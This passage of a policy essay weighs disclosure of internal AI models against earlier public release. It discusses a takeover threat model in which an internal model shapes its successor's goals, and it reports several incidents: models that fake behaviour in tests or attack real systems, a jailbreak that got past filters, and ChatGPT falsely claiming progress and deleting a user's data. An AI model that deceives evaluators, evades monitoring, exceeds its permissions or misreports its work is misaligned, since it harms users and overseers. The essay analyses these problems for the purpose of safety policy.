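Disclosure could reveal a company's research strategy. If a company reported that it had moved much of its computing to internal research, rivals might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only broad summaries, delaying the release of sensitive facts, and giving the details to regulators or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. This approach would protect most trade secrets, although even a broad summary could worry a rival.

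Details of a company's monitoring could also help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would keep those details confidential but publish more about how the company trains its models to behave well. Delaney and colleagues add that companies should consider whether a misbehaving model could get access to the report.

Companies may also look less carefully for problems if they have to publish what they find, because they fear embarrassment. Confidential reviews reduce this problem, but a regulator could still object to what it read. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company is better off finding a weakness early. That is true for the company as a whole, but less so for a manager whose project would stop.

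They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a process. Later reports could reuse tests and documents that the company already produces. But they did not estimate the staff time or money needed, and frequent updates could encourage rushed reports. Delaney and colleagues would reduce the work by letting companies reuse recent tests and write short reports when little has changed.

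People outside a company may be unable to tell whether its report is accurate. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. That deterrent works best when an incident is eventually discovered, and a flaw in an internal model may never be. They therefore also want stronger outside checks, such as METR's examinations of internal models.

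## Would earlier public release be safer than keeping models inside?

Many legal duties and company safeguards start only at release, so a developer that worries about a model can delay selling it while its own staff keep using it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the AI Futures notes blog, argues that this may do more harm than good. It advises against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use. The author is tentative, but thinks release looks good on most people's beliefs and values unless they care only about human misuse over the next few weeks or months.

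### The case for releasing early

The post describes an AI takeover in which a company uses a model internally to automate AI research, and that model builds a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it has the goals and ability to do so. A safety test just before release may come too late, even though the takeover happens afterwards, because the first model has already shaped the successor's goals. A successor capable of taking over might also fake good behaviour in the test, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release, or escape. Rivalry between companies or countries would add to the pressure to release such a useful model.

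Earlier release is supposed to help during the first step. Outside researchers can study a stronger model and find its faults, and the public and governments see what exists while they still have time to respond. The gap between the company and everyone else narrows, and defenders get the same tools as attackers. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few officials see the fastest progress while the public's models lag months behind, which contributes to the lack of an effective response.

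Early release makes outsiders more likely to notice and object in time if a company is building a misaligned successor, but it doesn't stop the company from building one. Its value therefore depends on how quickly outsiders react. One reader of the post drew the more direct conclusion that companies should delay development and internal use.

The author thinks it would probably have been best to release Claude Mythos soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. The author puts the delay at four months and growing, although the comparable Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June. In a footnote, the author says that companies should release a model that can nearly or fully automate AI research before they use it for that research, which would reverse the present order. The author concedes that internal use helps a company judge a model's alignment,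 but would prefer the company to try the model on lower-stakes work first.

### The case for holding back

Withdrawing a model after release doesn't undo the attacks that people have already built with it. Withholding a model also gives defenders time, which Nolan (2026) reported was Anthropic's purpose in restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April. Just Security notes that organisations have long taken weeks or months to install patches. That time is limited, though. According to WIRED's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, wanted people to prepare for similar abilities to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months.

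Safeguards also take time to develop. If Anthropic had released Mythos soon after training, the model would have lacked the filters that Anthropic was willing to rely on by June. A jailbreak got past even those within three days of Fable 5's launch. This is a serious problem for the proposal, but the post argues that Mythos was not dangerous enough for it to matter much.

According to the post, the biggest downside of early release is plausibly that it would speed up rivals' AI research. Other developers could use the model to automate their own research or train on its answers, which would shrink the leader's advantage. The suggested remedy is to block customers from using the model for advanced AI research. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5, but hid the restriction from users. Velosa recounts that *Fortune* reported the hidden limits a day after launch, and that Anthropic apologised and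 made them visible within 24 hours. Blocking AI research also weakens the case for release, because outsiders would learn least about the ability that matters most to the post's argument.

A company could instead try to keep its public models permanently behind its internal ones, so that defenders with early access always have an advantage. The author doubts that companies have the discipline to do this. If a company later released a much stronger model all at once, society would be less prepared than if public models had improved gradually.

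Some of the staff and others who spoke to Mills wanted future models kept inside, while some wanted companies to stop training new ones. Keeping new models inside widens the gap between internal and public models, whereas stopping training does not and also meets the post's condition that a delay should cover development. The split partly reflects whether people think anyone can solve the problem of control. One researcher told Mills that models truly smarter than people would succeed in tricking them. If so, neither customers nor internal testers could be relied on to find the fault.

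OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed releases in different ways, and OpenAI's was better by the post's standard. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra while still planning to release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview throughout its restricted release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

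### How dangerous is misuse now?

Whether earlier release is safer depends heavily on how well filters block misuse. In the invented example used earlier, misuse and misalignment do harm of the same size. If filters stop 95% of misuse attempts, releasing the model 15 weeks sooner would add as much expected harm from misuse as misalignment would cause in about three years, so early release would have to prevent at least that much misalignment harm to be safer. If filters stop 99.9%, it would have to prevent only about 6% of one year's misalignment risk.

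The author would reject the assumption that the harms are equal, because a takeover would be permanent, whereas most attacks by people using a Mythos-level model would not be. If misalignment would do 100 times as much harm, early release with the weaker filters would only have to prevent about 3% of one year's risk. This answer works better for hacking than for biology, because someone who used a model to start a pandemic could also do enormous, lasting harm. The author accepts that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology, but thinks refusals can reduce that risk while hindering defenders less.

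Nobody has released a Mythos-level model without strong filters, so the evidence on current misuse is indirect. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the June suspension of both models did not improve safety. Also in June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If that were right, withholding one American model would do little to limit attackers. But the Chinese systems would have caught up much sooner than the 6 to 24 months Graham mentioned in April, so the evaluations may not have tested everything Mythos can do.

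*AI safety is not a model property*, an older piece from AI as Normal Technology, argues that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. For example, a phishing email looks like any other email, so a scanner that checks its links works better than a model that refuses to write emails. This argument is less convincing for Mythos Preview, which can find a flaw and write the attack, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The model then does the dangerous part of the work itself, so a filter on the model or a delay in its release can limit the danger.

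### Do outsiders find faults that developers miss?

Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5 said that pre-launch testing had found little misaligned behaviour, about as much as in Claude Opus 4.8. In September, after studying the model's attack on real systems, Anthropic wrote that its audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A developer's own tests can therefore miss important problems, but it is unclear whether customers would have found this one.

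| Fault | How it came to light | Did it take a public release? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 kept mentioning goblins | Users and OpenAI's staff noticed | Release helped |
| GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search | OpenAI audited customers' conversations | Probably not, since replaying old conversations would have shown it |
| Fable 5 secretly limited help with AI research | Researchers read its system card | Publishing the card may have been enough |
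| Mythos 5 attacked real systems | Anthropic searched its test records after OpenAI's announcement | No |
| An OpenAI model built for long tasks broke safety rules | OpenAI found this during internal use | No |

The goblin mentions were harmless, but they came from a fault in training. The Deep Feed (2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had also favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, and the habit then spread into wider training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, after it had begun training GPT-5.5. An earlier release might have exposed the problem sooner, which supports the post's argument. The episode also shows how easily a fault can pass to the next model before anyone acts on what users report.

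OpenAI thinks some faults appear only in real use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models look for conversations in which a ChatGPT user's mood got worse. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in those conversations. In one, it misread an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted the user's data. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and falsely claimed to have made progress.

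These faults are real, and some involve dishonesty. But the method relies on users getting upset, and customers have no reason to be upset by a model that corrupts its successor's training. The worst behaviour of 2026 happened in hacking tests and on company systems, where customers could not see it. Release therefore seems to be a good check on how a model treats its users but a weak one on what it does inside the company.

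A developer can also get some of the benefit of a release without releasing the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking old conversations, removing the final answer and having the new model write a new one. OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were about ten times larger. It also replayed 120,000 of its employees' agent sessions, with another model imitating the software tools, to see how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

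The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and rare attempts at sabotage would fall below that threshold. It also needs a large stock of real conversations, and a company that stopped selling models would slowly run out of recent ones. Independent researchers lack such data, but they could do a rougher version with public conversations if they were given access to the model. When OpenAI tried the method with public conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

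Releasing a filtered version gives outsiders only part of what they need to evaluate a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to the weaker Opus 4.8. The article concludes that nobody outside can measure the underlying model directly. This is less of a problem for studying misalignment than for studying hacking ability, because the filters leave most ordinary coding alone.

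Release lets rival developers test one another's models. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of misbehaviour on 14 models from six developers. All eight models from other companies were publicly available, and the only model without a general release was Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. Few outsiders other than competitors have both the expertise and the motive to find faults in a model, but competitors need access to test it.

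### How much does secrecy help a company's leaders?

There is almost no evidence on whether earlier release would make it harder for a developer's leaders to use a secret model to gain power, since nobody has publicly documented a case. Release would remove their exclusive access to that model, but staff would still have the unfiltered version and probably a newer model, so early release would shorten the leaders' advantage without ending it.

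Knowing that a model exists might give the public some of the protection that releasing it would. METR gives the example of an image generator that makes photorealistic fakes, where people who know about the ability can distrust images even if they never use the tool. This knowledge helps against deception, but it does less against a company that uses a model to outpace its competitors, because rivals and regulators would need comparable tools to keep up.

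### Options between secrecy and full release

| Option | What it lowers | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Release to approved users | Misuse by the general public, and the number of unpatched flaws | Leaks through partners, and the power of whoever chooses them |
| Outside testers with access to internal models | The chance that misalignment goes unnoticed | Accidents and leaks outside the company |
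| Public reports without release | Ignorance of what exists | Rivals' haste and thieves' interest |

**Release to approved users** has become common for models with hacking or biological abilities, as CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) notes. It can support defenders directly. Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's participants $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. *Beware delaying public deployment* nevertheless argues that such programmes miss most of the benefits of public release, because a few dozen organisations can't show the public what a model does.

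Restricted release also requires someone to choose which organisations get access. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a report that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, partly from fear that the model would reach the wrong hands and partly from concern that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. A government that uses the model and influences who else may use it has an advantage, so restricted release can move exclusive access from one small group to another.

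**Outside testers** are the option aimed most directly at misalignment, because they can examine internal models and records that customers never see. METR designed its pilot at four companies to assess each company at regular intervals rather than each model at launch, so it could cover a model that is never sold. Anthropic has since given METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate the company's hacking incidents. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits staff to share confidential information. Anthropic had already found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, without help from customers.

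Testing has its own risks. During a UK AI Security Institute exercise, Mythos 5 acted against real targets. Testing also depends on companies' goodwill, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected which redactions it challenged. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that a developer may prefer not to discover a danger it can't fix, which is a reason to have outsiders lead the search. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls for Congress to make outside evaluation compulsory. Companies could then no longer withdraw quietly, though testers would still need their help to understand the systems.

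**Public reports** are the easiest of these options, and they have revealed more than one might expect. In April Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use. Its August report disclosed Model 2 and the missing biological filters. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet. He also notes that the August report covered events only up to a month before publication, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

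A report also gives outsiders something to ask about. After Anthropic disclosed its first three hacking incidents, Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether the company could confirm there were no others. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. But Casar could only ask, and a reader of a risk report can't run the model to check the company's description. Reports may also attract thieves, since METR notes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some security.
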